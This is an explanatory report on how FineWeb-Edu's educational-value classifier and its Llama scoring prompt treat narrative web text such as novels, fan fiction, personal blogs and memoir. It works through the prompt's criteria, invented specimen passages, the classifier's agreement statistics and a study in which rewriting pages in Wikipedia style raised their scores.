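# How Educational-Value Scoring Treats Fiction, Personal Blogs and Memoir in Web Training Data

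## What educational-value scoring is and which kinds of narrative it meets

Educational-value scoring is a method of choosing which web pages a language model learns from. A large language model reads a sample of pages and marks each one from 0 to 5 for how useful it would be in teaching schoolchildren. A much smaller model learns to reproduce those marks and then scores every page in the collection. The people building the collection drop the pages that fall below a chosen score. The method's main public product is FineWeb-Edu, which was released in 2024 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. It contains about 1.3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

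Language models first learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the text is the pretraining corpus. Later stages, which train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, use far less text, so most of the text a model is trained on, whatever the subject, comes from the pretraining corpus.

### From Common Crawl to FineWeb-Edu

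Most of that text comes from the web. Anyone without their own web crawler usually gets it from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been saving copies of public web pages since 2007. The April 2024 crawl alone held 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's technical post introducing the corpus.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that raw web crawls contain menus, boilerplate, gibberish and text repeated thousands of times, all of which can make a model worse. But filtering too hard leaves too little text to train on. To decide which filters to keep, the team trained pairs of small models (1.7 billion parameters) that differed only in whether their training text had gone through a given filter, and kept the filter if scores on a set of standard tests went up. In this field, "quality" mostly means that training on the text improves such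 scores, though Hugging Face concedes in its post that the term is not well defined.

To build FineWeb, the team extracted the main text from 96 crawls, dropped sites on a blocklist of adult content, kept pages that a language detector classified as English, and removed repetitive ones. This left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each crawl reduced the total to 20 trillion, and further rules about punctuation, repeated lines and very short lines reduced it to 15 trillion. Judging from the rules themselves rather than from measurements, a few of them probably affect fiction before educational scoring begins. The adult blocklist may remove some fan fiction sites, and the rule against pages made mostly of lines under 30 characters is likely to remove some verse and song lyrics.

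FineWeb-Edu adds one more filter. The team took 460,000 random pages from a single crawl, from February and March 2024, and had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score them using a prompt that focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. (Hugging Face's post gives the sample size as 500,000 pages.) Running that model over all of FineWeb would have been far too expensive, so the team trained a small classifier on the scores. Even the classifier needed 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s to score the corpus. The team rounded its decimal output to a whole number, so a page passes a threshold of 3 if the classifier scores it above 2.5.

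Most web pages score low. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the card that documents the small model, lists the scores Llama gave to 46,867 pages held back for testing. Those scores work out to 57% of pages getting a 1 and only 9% getting a 3 or better. A short story does not have to be singled out to fail, since about nine in ten pages score below 3.

The team tried several thresholds and chose 3 as a compromise. Higher thresholds improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly lowered them on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which covers physical common sense. Hugging Face also released a version with a threshold of 2, because it too did well on the tests and kept far more text.

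| Corpus | Lowest score kept | Tokens | Share of FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | no cut | about 15 trillion | 100% |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser version | 2 | 5.4 trillion | 36% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3 | 1.3 trillion | about 9% |

The shares in the last column are calculated from the published sizes. Hugging Face says the cut at 3 removed 92% of the data, which would leave 8%; rounding may account for the difference. The figures are from the original release. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* dataset card now lists more than 18.5 trillion tokens for the parent corpus, with crawls up to June 2025.

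### Narrative, exposition and format

Narrative includes more than fiction. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence of events that a narrator tells from some agent's point of view, in a concrete setting, and treats it as a matter of degree. One of the paper's examples is a few sentences about a job interview, in which the writer walks in, sees that the panel is twice the expected size, feels their hands start to shake, and gets through the first question. The passage has a viewpoint, an emotion and a change in the person's state, but almost no setting, since it could be any room on any day. Readers can't tell from the passage whether the interview really happened, and the definition doesn't depend on it.

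Exposition explains its subject directly, as a textbook or an encyclopedia does. An article on how juries reach a verdict is exposition. A chapter in which one juror changes her mind and has to face the other eleven is narrative, though a reader might learn a fair amount about juries from it. Many pages combine the two, such as history textbooks that narrate events and blog posts that interrupt an anecdote to explain how a mortgage works.

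Researchers need coarser labels to count such things across trillions of tokens. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. Topic is what a page is about. Format is its style, intent and venue, such as a news article, a product page, a tutorial or a piece of creative writing. The two are nearly independent, so knowing a page's topic doesn't help much in guessing its format.

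That matters because Penedo and colleagues checked their own filter by topic. They grouped 50,000 pages from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu by content, and found that the filtered set had more pages on education and on history, culture and politics, and fewer on entertainment, film and theatre. These counts don't show whether the filter removed fiction, because a page about theatre is usually a review or a listing, and a novel about a shipwreck is not about entertainment. Wettig and colleagues instruct their labelling model to file a book excerpt about a first date under social life, not literature. They also grouped pages automatically, with a method related to the one Penedo and colleagues used, and the groups matched topic much more closely than format (0.46 against 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match).

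Two ratios do most of the work once formats have labels. The retention rate of a format is the share of its tokens that survives a given cut. The amplification factor is the format's share of the corpus after the cut divided by its share before, which comes to the same thing as

amplification factor = retention rate of the format ÷ retention rate of the whole corpus.

If a hypothetical format supplies 100 billion tokens to FineWeb and 3 billion of them pass at threshold 3, its retention rate is 3%. The corpus as a whole keeps about 8.7%, so the format's share of the corpus falls to about a third of what it was (3 / 8.7 ≈ 0.34). If 20 billion tokens had passed instead, the format would have lost four fifths of its text, but its share would have more than doubled. Because a format can lose most of its text and still gain share, it is easy to quote whichever of the two numbers suits an argument.

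### Novels, fan fiction, personal blogs and memoir

Novels that are out of copyright are online in full, sometimes on one very long page and often split into chapters. Newer ones appear as sample chapters, excerpts in reviews and interviews, or serials that the author posts while still writing. Wettig and colleagues classify chapters of novels as Creative Writing, along with short stories, poems and song lyrics, so any figure for that format covers verse as well as prose.

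Fan fiction consists of stories that fans write about characters and worlds from someone else's book, film or game. Most of it is posted in chapters on dedicated archives, with tags at the top and often an author's note asking for comments. The list of formats does not mention fan fiction, but the definition of Creative Writing should cover it. No figure for that format separates it from published fiction.

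Personal blogs have their own category, for pages in which an individual typically relates personal experiences and opinions. Posts vary in how much narrative they contain, from a day-by-day account of a week in hospital, which has every element of the definition above, to a list of complaints about a phone company, which may have none.

Memoir is the hardest of the four to find in the counts because no single category covers it. The format scheme places it in Nonfiction Writing, with long reads, profiles, editorials, essays and obituaries, but reserves that category for journalists and other professional writers. A memoir extract in a magazine goes there. A retired nurse's account of her first year on the wards will probably count as a personal blog if it appears on her own website, and the same story told in a discussion thread would count as a Comment Section.

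The classifier scores all four one page or extract at a time, without considering anything outside it. Hugging Face lists this as a limitation on the classifier's model card. For example, the classifier scores chapter twelve of a novel without the eleven chapters before it.

Narrative also appears in short passages that format labels would miss. The example record on the FineWeb dataset card is a 69-token note about peanut crème brûlée from a recipe site. In it, a chef called Tony suggests putting crushed peanuts on top, the writer thinks it's a great idea, and the result is excellent. The note is a very small story, with two people and a decision, but a format classifier would almost certainly label it a recipe.

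### Why the question comes up, and who uses the corpus

Stories are where text most often shows an agent who wants something, weighs what to do, acts and faces the consequences. A novel can spend three hundred pages on one person deciding whether to keep a promise when doing so would hurt them. Researchers studying how pretraining shapes a model's dispositions, meaning its settled tendencies in how it treats people and makes choices, therefore have reason to ask how much narrative the corpus contained. FineWeb-Edu is a convenient base for such work because it is free, large, documented and known to produce good test scores, though it is unclear how often studies of dispositions start from it. If the scoring reduces the share of stories, researchers who use the corpus unmodified will train on less narrative without meaning to. Only training experiments can show whether training on fewer stories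 makes a model worse.

In February 2026, the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* reported that no study had yet investigated how much narrative text pretraining data contains. Johnson and colleagues published such a study in June. It covers Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens from web pages, books, news and social media, but not FineWeb-Edu.

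FineWeb-Edu is still in use. Hugging Face last updated both versions in July 2025, and its *FineWeb-Edu* collection page shows about 327,000 recent downloads for the version with a cutoff score of 3, against 9,100 for the version with a cutoff of 2. Downloads are a crude measure because one automated job can account for thousands, but the gap suggests that people who say FineWeb-Edu nearly always mean the stricter version. The training library Oumi (2025) has a built-in loader for it. In March 2026, *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) released 10.18 billion tokens of it, with each passage labelled for content, tone and purpose, for research on training, steering and auditing models.

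Researchers have used the classifier and its prompt more widely than the corpus. Wettig and colleagues compared their own method against two standard quality filters, one of which was the classifier. For *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) at IBM had a different model score 600,000 FineWeb pages with a similar prompt, and trained one of their filters partly on the results. But they call the strict cut's removal of around 90% of the data aggressive, and they built their own corpus to keep about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

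Most of what the leading commercial models train on is unknown because the companies that make them don't publish the data, though some have outlined how they filter it. Microsoft's report on its Phi-3 models mentions web data heavily filtered by "educational level", and Meta used an earlier Llama model to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3. Outsiders can inspect FineWeb-Edu, but findings about it apply to the private corpora only to the extent that the filters are similar, which nobody outside the companies can check.

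The closest thing to a successor is Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu*, a corpus of PDF documents with more than 350 billion tokens in 69 languages. According to *FinePDFs* (2025), the company scored about 300,000 PDF samples with a newer annotator model, Qwen3-235B, trained new classifiers on the scores, and kept the top 10% of documents in each language. The team also wrote a second educational prompt that gave credit for analytical depth and expert knowledge and dropped the focus on school. Models trained on its selections did hardly better than models trained on unfiltered text. The team kept the older style of prompt, which gives points for material that suits a grade-school classroom, because it produced better results than every alternative they tried.

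## What the scoring prompt rewards, read against a story

The prompt given to Llama-3-70B-Instruct is about 350 words long, and Penedo and colleagues print it in an appendix. It doesn't tell the model to mark fiction down, and it doesn't mention fiction, character, motive, moral judgement or literary merit. If a story scores badly, it is because the prompt awards points for other things.

The prompt opens with the general question of whether the page "could be useful in an educational setting" for teaching at primary and grade-school level. (Hugging Face describes the target as grade school and middle school, though the words "middle school" don't appear in the prompt.) An English teacher could say yes for a great many stories, but the score comes from five narrower criteria, worth one point each. The criteria are followed by the page itself and an instruction to justify the total in up to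 100 words and finish with the number.

### Why the points work like a ladder

The FineWeb-Edu team tried several ways of having a model score text, including a single rating where the model chooses among ready-made descriptions. They settled on an additive scale from earlier work by Yuan and colleagues because it lets the model reason about each point as it awards it.

The FineWeb-Edu scale only makes sense if each criterion describes a better kind of page than the last, and the scorer moves up until a description no longer fits. On this reading, a story can't miss the point for information and still earn one for being well written, as it could on a truly additive scale. The second point shows why the criteria can't simply be added up. It is for a page that "does not align closely with educational standards", so, taken literally, an excellent textbook chapter would lose that point and could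 never score 5.

The scoring prompt puts stories at a disadvantage because it gives credit for a clear style only on the top two steps. On the wording alone, a very clearly written short story with no facts in it can score 0, while a page of basic facts can score 2 even if it is badly organised, incoherent and full of advertising.

One published reply suggests that models do treat the prompt as a ladder. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) reused the prompt, adding only the page's language, and printed one response from a newer model, Qwen3.5. The response gave a 3 to a Danish gardening article about deutzia, a flowering shrub. Its justification compares the article to a tutorial or encyclopedia entry, lists the lack of exercises as a shortcoming, and concludes that the page falls short of a textbook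 chapter, all without going through the five points in turn.

The reply also applies a loose standard for what belongs in a curriculum. Few schools probably teach much about deutzia, a shrub, yet the model credited the article with introducing key botanical concepts to children. A scorer could apply the same loose standard to a story, but the prompt's wording makes that less likely, as going through its points in order shows.

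### The five points in order

The first point is for a page with "some basic information relevant to educational topics". A historical novel can earn it in passing, for example when a ship's surgeon explains why the crew's gums are bleeding. The information in a scene between two sisters is all about the sisters, and an invented fact, such as what a dragon eats, presumably doesn't count. The prompt never defines "educational topics", so a scorer who reasons that literature is a school subject could give the point to any story. That would reward the story for being literature, even though it supplies no information about literature.

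The second point, for partial fit with educational standards, is probably the easiest for personal writing to earn once it has the first. The description allows superficial treatment and a mixture of educational and other material, so a travel diary with one paragraph on a cathedral's history qualifies. A story with no educational material does not earn the point.

At the published cut of 3, whether a page is kept depends on the third point, which requires that it be suitable for educational use and that it "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". Many stories meet the first condition but have trouble with the second, because they use concepts and mostly leave readers to name them. A poem can have a metaphor in every line without introducing the concept of metaphor, which is usually explained in an accompanying worksheet. Fiction about courts, wars or laboratories should have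 a better chance than fiction about a marriage, because it more often has to explain how something works.

The third criterion explicitly allows for pages whose concepts are too complex for grade-school pupils, so a novel does not fail it just for being written for adults.

The fourth point adds a limit on difficulty, as it is for material at "a level not higher than grade school". The page should also resemble a textbook chapter or a tutorial, with "exercises and solutions" and very little irrelevant information. A story on its own has no exercises, and much of what makes it a story (the weather, the small talk before the argument starts) is irrelevant to a lesson. A reading passage in a workbook or a teacher's edition of a novel could meet the description. This doesn't affect FineWeb-Edu as published, only stricter corpora with a cutoff of 4.

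The fifth point is for pages that are outstanding for teaching young children. Its description asks for "profound and thorough insights into the subject matter", the only phrase in the prompt that might also fit a great novel. It also asks for detailed reasoning, which a chapter about a character deciding whether to keep a promise might provide. But the same sentence excludes any non-educational or complex content, and a page can hardly earn the fifth point without first earning the fourth, which is for pages that resemble a textbook.

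### Five specimens

Five invented passages make it easier to see where scorers could disagree. The scores that follow are an interpretation of the prompt's wording, and no model or human marker produced them.

- Novel opening: The ferry was an hour late, and Ines had already decided twice not to board it. Her brother stood at the rail with the deeds to the house inside his coat. He had told their mother that he'd burned them.
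- Fan fiction: (Chapter 4, sorry for the wait, comments keep me going!) Watson put the letter back exactly where he had found it. "You read it," said Holmes, without turning from the window, and Watson, who had never once managed to lie to him, said that he hadn't.
- Blog post: So my sister and I aren't speaking again. I told her I couldn't lend her the money, which wasn't true, and then Dad told her it wasn't true. I keep writing her a text and deleting it.
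- Memoir: The consultant drew my kidneys on the back of an envelope and shaded the parts that had stopped working. Dialysis would do their job, he said, by passing my blood through a filter for four hours, three times a week. I nodded and asked whether I could still drive to Leeds on Thursday.
- Fable with questions: A shepherd boy cried wolf twice for fun, and both times the villagers came running. When a real wolf came he cried out again, and nobody moved. Why did the villagers stay at home the third time? Was that fair of them?

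| Specimen | Basic information | Partial fit | Curriculum concepts | Like a textbook | Outstanding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel opening | arguable | arguable | arguable | no | no | 0–3 |
| Fan fiction | arguable | arguable | no | no | no | 0–2 |
| Blog post | arguable | no | no | no | no | 0–1 |
| Memoir | yes | arguable | arguable | no | no | 1–3 |
| Fable with questions | yes | yes | yes | arguable | no | 3–4 |

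The novel opening has the widest range of plausible scores. A strict scorer would find no facts in it except that a ferry is late, and give it 0. A generous scorer might give it as much as 3, because an English lesson on suspense could use it to show how much the author achieves by delaying the last sentence.

The prompt's wording doesn't distinguish fan fiction from a published novel, so the fan fiction should score just as high. It uses the same devices, and the first criterion expressly tolerates clutter like the author's note at the top. The table puts the fan fiction lower on the assumption that scorers have an idea of what schools teach and that few would include fan fiction in it.

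A score of 1 seems about the most one could defend for the blog post. The passage describes a particular family conflict but doesn't discuss family conflict in general, which is arguably a topic in personal and social education.

The memoir's score depends on its middle sentence, which explains how dialysis works. That is plainly basic information, and a school biology lesson could reasonably cover the kidneys, so a generous scorer could let the whole passage through at 3. A stricter one would call a single sentence a superficial overview and give the passage a 2, or give it a 1 because it is really about a frightened man. Without that sentence, the memoir would score the same as the blog post. The part about him asking to drive to Leeds shows how he is taking the news, but it earns no points either way.

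Only the fable reaches 3 on a strict reading. Its questions look like an exercise, and primary schools teach comprehension. A scorer could withhold the fourth point because the fable has no answers and little content. Without the two questions, the fable would raise the same doubts as the novel opening, though a scorer might treat it more leniently because it's simple and has a familiar lesson. Adding two questions to the novel opening, such as "Why might her brother have kept the deeds?", would probably raise its score to 3.

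Four of the five passages center on a lie: the brother lies to his mother, Watson to Holmes, the blogger to her sister, and the boy to the village. A reader could learn something about lying from any of them, and the blog post is arguably the most honest about how it feels afterwards. Under the scoring prompt, a passage about a lie becomes educational when someone adds a question about it.

Writing about a story should therefore score higher than the story itself. A page that reproduced the novel's opening and then explained foreshadowing would meet the curriculum criterion more easily than the opening alone. A page with only the explanation might score higher still, because it would contain less irrelevant information. A corpus selected this way could contain very little literature despite having plenty of text about it.

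### How Llama's scores compare with the reading

Hugging Face has released the pages that Llama scored, together with the scores. Its published summary of the pages held back for testing counts them by score, not by genre, so it doesn't show how stories scored. The typical score was 1, which more than half of those pages got.

In *Do you have samples with scores in 0-1.5 range?*, a user called RASMUS asked for low-scoring pages to help train a Finnish version of the classifier. Loubna Ben Allal of the FineWeb team replied that 70% of the training annotations were already below 2. Among the held-out pages, the share is 69%.

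If pages must earn the points in order, the same counts also show where they stop earning them. The percentages here are calculated from the figures in Hugging Face's model card.

| Score | Pages with at least this score | Share of the pages on the step below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,173 | 88% |
| 2 | 14,661 | 36% |
| 3 | 4,339 | 30% |
| 4 | 932 | 21% |
| 5 | 125 | 13% |

Llama gave the first point to nearly nine in ten pages. These were random pages from FineWeb, which has a lot of text about business, entertainment and real estate, so Llama must have applied the criterion of basic information on an educational topic loosely. The 0 predicted above for the novel opening, the fan fiction or the blog post now looks too low, because it would put them in the bottom eighth of the web. They are more likely to score 1, as most web pages do.

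A low score is therefore not evidence that the prompt penalizes stories in particular. That would require showing that stories pass less often than other pages. About 93 in every 1,000 held-out pages scored 3 or higher. A rate of 20 in 1,000 for stories would mean that the prompt penalizes them, while 90 in 1,000 would mean that they do about as well as other pages. Someone could make this comparison with the released annotations after labelling the pages by format.

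The table also shows that most pages stop earning points before the curriculum criterion, which requires a page to introduce a concept properly. Nearly two thirds of the pages that earn the first point fail to earn the second. Most web pages stop because they lack educational content of any kind, and personal blogs and fan fiction probably stop for the same reason. The word "introduces" matters mainly for the minority of stories that get past the second step, such as historical fiction or a memoir with some medicine in it.

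The few published scores for individual pages can only serve as illustrations. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) prints three web pages with the scores that the small classifier gave them. The classifier learned from Llama's scores, so its scores are only indirect evidence of how Llama would mark a page. Human markers using the same prompt were stricter than a Llama model.

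One of the pages is a first-person note about a cup of tea. The writer picks the chocolate chips out of the filter, puts them into the cup, and notices the tea getting sweeter towards the bottom. The page scored 0.52, which rounds to 1. Another, a chatty post containing a haiku about what happens when the rain stops, scored −0.04. The third describes a classroom activity in which pupils decode a hidden message in binary, and it scored 4.17.

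The scores for the last two are almost the reverse of what a teacher might expect. The binary page is a blurb for a worksheet, with a list of occasions for using it and picture credits, but no explanation of binary code. The haiku post contains a poem and what amounts to a writing exercise, since the blogger invites readers to reply with a haiku that starts from the poem's last line. A primary-school teacher could use that the next morning. But the blurb mentions students, a lesson and homework, while the haiku post has "lol" in its first sentence. Two pages can't establish a pattern, but these fit the suspicion that text about schooling has an advantage over text that a school could use.

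### Why grade school, and whether literature counts

Penedo and colleagues explain that they aimed the prompt at grade-school level to stop the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers, a reason unrelated to stories. A model asked only for educational value might well rate a physics abstract above a clear explanation of why the sky is blue. Hugging Face still wanted to keep some advanced material, and notes that a threshold of 3 does so. It also recommends 3 because the classifier may favour academic-looking pages at higher scores.

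All of these precautions concern text that is too hard. A love story isn't too hard but doesn't explain anything, and the designers' published reasons don't cover that case. The model card's limitations mention higher education and specialised fields but not fiction.

The choice of model may have affected how stories scored. Hugging Face also tried two of Mistral's Mixtral models, and a jury that pooled their scores with Llama's, before deciding that Llama alone was the most reliable. A phrase like "educational topics" leaves a lot to the scorer's interpretation, so every page's score depended on how one model interpreted it. Members of a jury might have disagreed about the novel's opening, which would have left some evidence of how arguable its score is.

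But schools teach literature. Children learn to read from stories and later study novels, so a story could count as curriculum content without anyone explaining it. The prompt's opening question supports this, since a short story could be useful in a classroom. The same argument raises the score for the opening of the novel to 3.

The reply has some merit, but it applies to only some of the narrative on the web. It holds for stories a teacher might assign, much less for fan fiction, and hardly at all for a blogger's account of a quarrel with her sister, though such pages also show people wanting things and treating each other well or badly.

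The reply also depends on the scorer treating a story as school material, which may depend on how famous the story is. A model of Llama's size was probably trained on many copies of the opening of *Great Expectations*, often next to study notes. It could give that opening points as a set text while giving none to an equally good story by an unknown writer. This is a guess, but anyone with access to the model could test it in an afternoon by changing the names in a few famous openings.

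Other ways of rating text for schools don't have this problem. *What Differentiates Educational Literature?* (2024) describes a web tool for English teachers and librarians that divides a text into chunks, predicts which stage of UK schooling each chunk suits, and displays the proportions. The tool doesn't penalize a novel for failing to explain things, because it estimates the level of a text and not how much information it contains. But it would be no use for finding textbooks, which is what the makers of FineWeb-Edu wanted to do.

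Researchers who have since adapted the prompt have mostly made the demand for information plainer. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), on a compact language model for Hindi, has a version that drops textbooks and exercises but keeps the school curriculum and the grade-school level. It uses a single rating from 1 to 5, the type that worked less well for Hugging Face. A text that is "not informative or educational" gets a 1, and every higher score requires the text to be at least somewhat informative. This version states outright what the original leaves a scorer to infer about stories, and the novel opening would have trouble scoring above 1.

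The version of the prompt in *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) both hurts and helps fiction. Its first point requires "factual or instructional content" in an academic field, which makes it harder to argue that a story qualifies simply by being literature. But its second point is for coherence and structure alone, so a page on any subject can earn it. The novel opening, the memoir and the blog post would each get that point, whereas the original prompt rewards coherence only in pages that are already educational.

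## Tests of the classifier: validation errors, rewritten pages and human scores

The small classifier's score determined whether a story got into FineWeb-Edu, regardless of the score Llama would have given it. Hugging Face has published enough about the classifier to show how often its scores differ from Llama's. Outside researchers have also tested how changing a page's style while keeping its facts the same affects its score. None of these tests used a separate set of stories.

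### From a page to a number

Most of the classifier is an encoder called Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, which has 110 million parameters. It converts a passage of text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and passages with similar content get similar lists. Hugging Face kept the encoder fixed and added a small output layer that turns the list into a single decimal number. The company trained this layer on about 450,000 of Llama's scores, going through them 20 times.

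Keeping the encoder fixed limited what the classifier could learn. If the encoder produces nearly identical numbers for two passages, the output layer has to give them nearly identical scores, even if Llama gave one a 1 and the other a 3. Suppose Llama awarded the curriculum point to a short story with a cleverly unreliable narrator but not to a clumsier story about the same events. An encoder trained for search may well produce similar numbers for both, because a person looking for one would probably be content with the other. This is an inference from the design, and testing it would require a set of stories scored by Llama.

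The encoder also accepts only 512 tokens at a time, roughly 350 to 400 words. In *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, divonysus asked how the team had handled longer pages, and Hugging Face replied that it had truncated them. The opening of a long page therefore determines whether the dataset includes the whole page. The data preview on Hugging Face's card for FineWeb-Edu includes a page of 159,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, which the classifier scored on about a third of one per cent of its text.

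For fiction, the first 400 words can be quite unlike the rest. A fan fiction page often starts with tags, a summary and an author's note. *Moby-Dick* opens with an etymology of "whale" that lists the word in a dozen or so languages, so if a site put the whole novel on one page, the classifier would be scoring something close to a dictionary entry. Most novels have openings that are less likely to score well. If a novel begins with a quarrel and explains inheritance law in chapter three, the explanation can affect the score only if the site splits the chapters into separate pages, which are scored separately. The same book can therefore pass in one edition and fail in another, depending on how each is divided into pages.

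### What a score of 3 means

The published code limits the classifier's output to the 0 to 5 scale and then rounds it to the nearest whole number, so a cutoff of 3 is equivalent to a cutoff of 2.5 on the unrounded score.

The released corpus follows the same rule. The lowest raw score in the card's preview is 2.52, and a travel article about Croatia with a raw score of 2.53 appears there as a 3. Of 40 pages listed in the preview, 25 have raw scores below 3, so a literal cut at 3.0 would have removed more than half of them. (They all come from one 2013 crawl, in alphabetical order of web address, so the proportion is only a rough guide.)

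One of the 25 is "The Independent Jane", a blog essay about freedom in Jane Austen's novels, which scored 2.75 and is included only because its score was rounded up. None of the 40 pages is fiction, judging by their opening lines. The closest is a history of flight, which scored 3.47 and begins like a story, with people in Lyons in September 1783 preparing a hot-air balloon for a journey.

In an outside check, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) ran the classifier on 10,000 snippets from each FineWeb release since 2015. Snippets scoring at least 3 held 8.3% of the tokens before 2022 and 9.7% since. The published corpus sizes imply a similar pass rate of about 8.7%.

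Other projects apply their thresholds to the raw scores, which makes the thresholds hard to compare. *IMU-1* (2026), a project on training small models cheaply, kept web text with a raw score above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second. For machine-written textbooks, it used lower thresholds of 2.0 and then 2.3. A raw threshold of 2.75 is stricter than FineWeb-Edu's "3" and is exactly the Austen essay's score.

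### How often the classifier agrees with Llama

Hugging Face's model card has a table showing how many of 46,867 held-out pages received each combination of Llama score and classifier score. The percentages in this part are calculated from those counts.

Llama scored 4,339 of the pages 3 or higher. The classifier passed 2,679 of these and rejected the other 1,660. It also passed 834 pages that Llama had scored below 3. The classifier therefore had a recall of 62% (the share of pages Llama scored 3 or higher that it passed) and a precision of 76% (the share of pages it passed that Llama had scored 3 or higher).

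| Lowest score kept | Passed by Llama | Passed by the classifier | Passed by both | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,661 | 14,657 | 11,362 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 4,339 | 3,513 | 2,679 | 62% | 76% |
| 4 | 932 | 488 | 307 | 33% | 63% |

The classifier reproduces Llama's scores fairly well at the looser threshold and poorly at the strict one. It rarely gives extreme scores. Llama gave 125 pages a 5, and the classifier gave one of them a 5.

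Hugging Face reports an F1 score of 82% at a threshold of 3. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. It is 0.68 for the pages the classifier keeps and 0.97 for the pages it rejects, where a high score is easy to get because nine in ten pages should be rejected. The average of the two is 0.83, so the reported figure is probably such an average. The proportion of good pages that the classifier keeps is about 62%, 20 points below the reported F1.

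In most of the errors, Llama's score and the classifier's differ by only one point. Of the 1,660 pages wrongly rejected, 1,473 had a 3 from Llama and a 2 from the classifier. Of the 834 wrongly accepted, 757 had a 2 from Llama and a 3 from the classifier. Hugging Face attributes the disagreements mostly to noise in Llama's scores. That is plausible for borderline pages, which Llama could easily have scored differently on a second attempt.

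A page's chances of getting in depend heavily on which score it had from Llama.

| Llama's score | Pages | Passed by the classifier at 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 70 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 764 | 7% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 1,867 | 55% |
| 4 or 5 | 932 | 812 | 87% |

Judging by the prompt's wording, Llama should give most stories a 1, some a 3, and very few anything higher. If stories enter the corpus at the same rate as other pages with the same scores, a story with a 1 has about one chance in 380 of getting in, and a story with a 3 has only slightly better than even odds. A page that resembles a textbook and gets a 4 is almost certain to enter. The classifier therefore errs most often on pages with a 3, the score that the better-rated stories are likely to get.

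The classifier's error rates may be different for stories, but Hugging Face doesn't break the errors down by genre. Suppose Llama would pass 50 stories out of 1,000. At the overall error rates, the classifier would pass about 31 of those 50 and wrongly accept about 19 of the other 950, so about 50 stories would still get in. But if the encoder gives most stories similar numbers, the classifier might pass only 15 of the 50 and 5 of the rest. The corpus would then have 20 stories instead of 50. Hugging Face's overall counts are consistent with either outcome.

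A cruder model gives some idea of how much the score depends on vocabulary. In *FineWeb-Edu FastText classifier*, kenhktsui used the same Llama scores to train a fastText classifier, which relies mainly on which words a page contains and takes little account of their order. It matched Llama's exact score on 68% of its test pages, while Hugging Face's classifier matched 71% on a slightly different test set. Giving every page a 1 would match 57%. The gap between the two classifiers is much wider at the cut of 3, where the fastText model's recall, calculated from its own counts, is only 40%.

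Word choice seems to be enough to recognise most of the pages that Llama scored low, but it is much less useful for finding those it scored high. A story about two sisters falling out contains few of the words common in textbooks, so it would start at a disadvantage under either model.

### The same facts in the style of Wikipedia

Agreement with Llama doesn't show which features of a page the classifier responds to. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried to find out by changing the style of pages while keeping their information. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each as a Wikipedia-style article. They told Qwen to keep every fact, add nothing new, preserve all names and dates, and stay within 10% of the original length.

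They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nemotron-CC, another filtered web corpus. All three use the same encoder.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores changed least, and a rise of 0.30 leaves the average page far below the cutoff, but some pages near the cutoff crossed it. The abstract gives the share of reversed decisions as about 7% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The body of the paper gives "over 7%" for the Mixtral version, 6% for FineWeb-Edu and 5% for the Nemotron version, so 6% is the better figure. The classifier passes about 7.5% of Hugging Face's held-out pages, so letting in another 6% would nearly double the number it accepts.

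At the stricter cutoff of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier wrongly admitted about 1% of the rewritten pages, and the two researchers rate it the least effective of the three classifiers at that cutoff.

Rewriting affected the scores of the three pages printed in the paper unevenly. The blurb for a classroom worksheet on binary code scored 4.17 before and 4.15 after. The chatty haiku post rose from −0.04 to 1.79, enough to enter the looser version of FineWeb-Edu. The first-person note about a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to enter FineWeb-Edu itself.

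The rewritten tea note has a heading about the preparation and experience of a notable cup of tea, and it replaces the original's "I" with "the user". It keeps the chocolate chips and the sweet last mouthfuls but loses the narrator, who was enjoying themselves a good deal. It adds no concept from any school curriculum. If this one page is any guide, a narrator's voice can lower a page's score by more than two points.

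However, besides changing the narrator, the rewriting added headings, turned fragments into full sentences and removed asides to the reader, and any of these changes could have raised the score. The classifier also receives only the first 512 tokens of a page, so a rewrite that moves a summary to the top of a long page changes the facts in those tokens, even though the full page contains the same facts.

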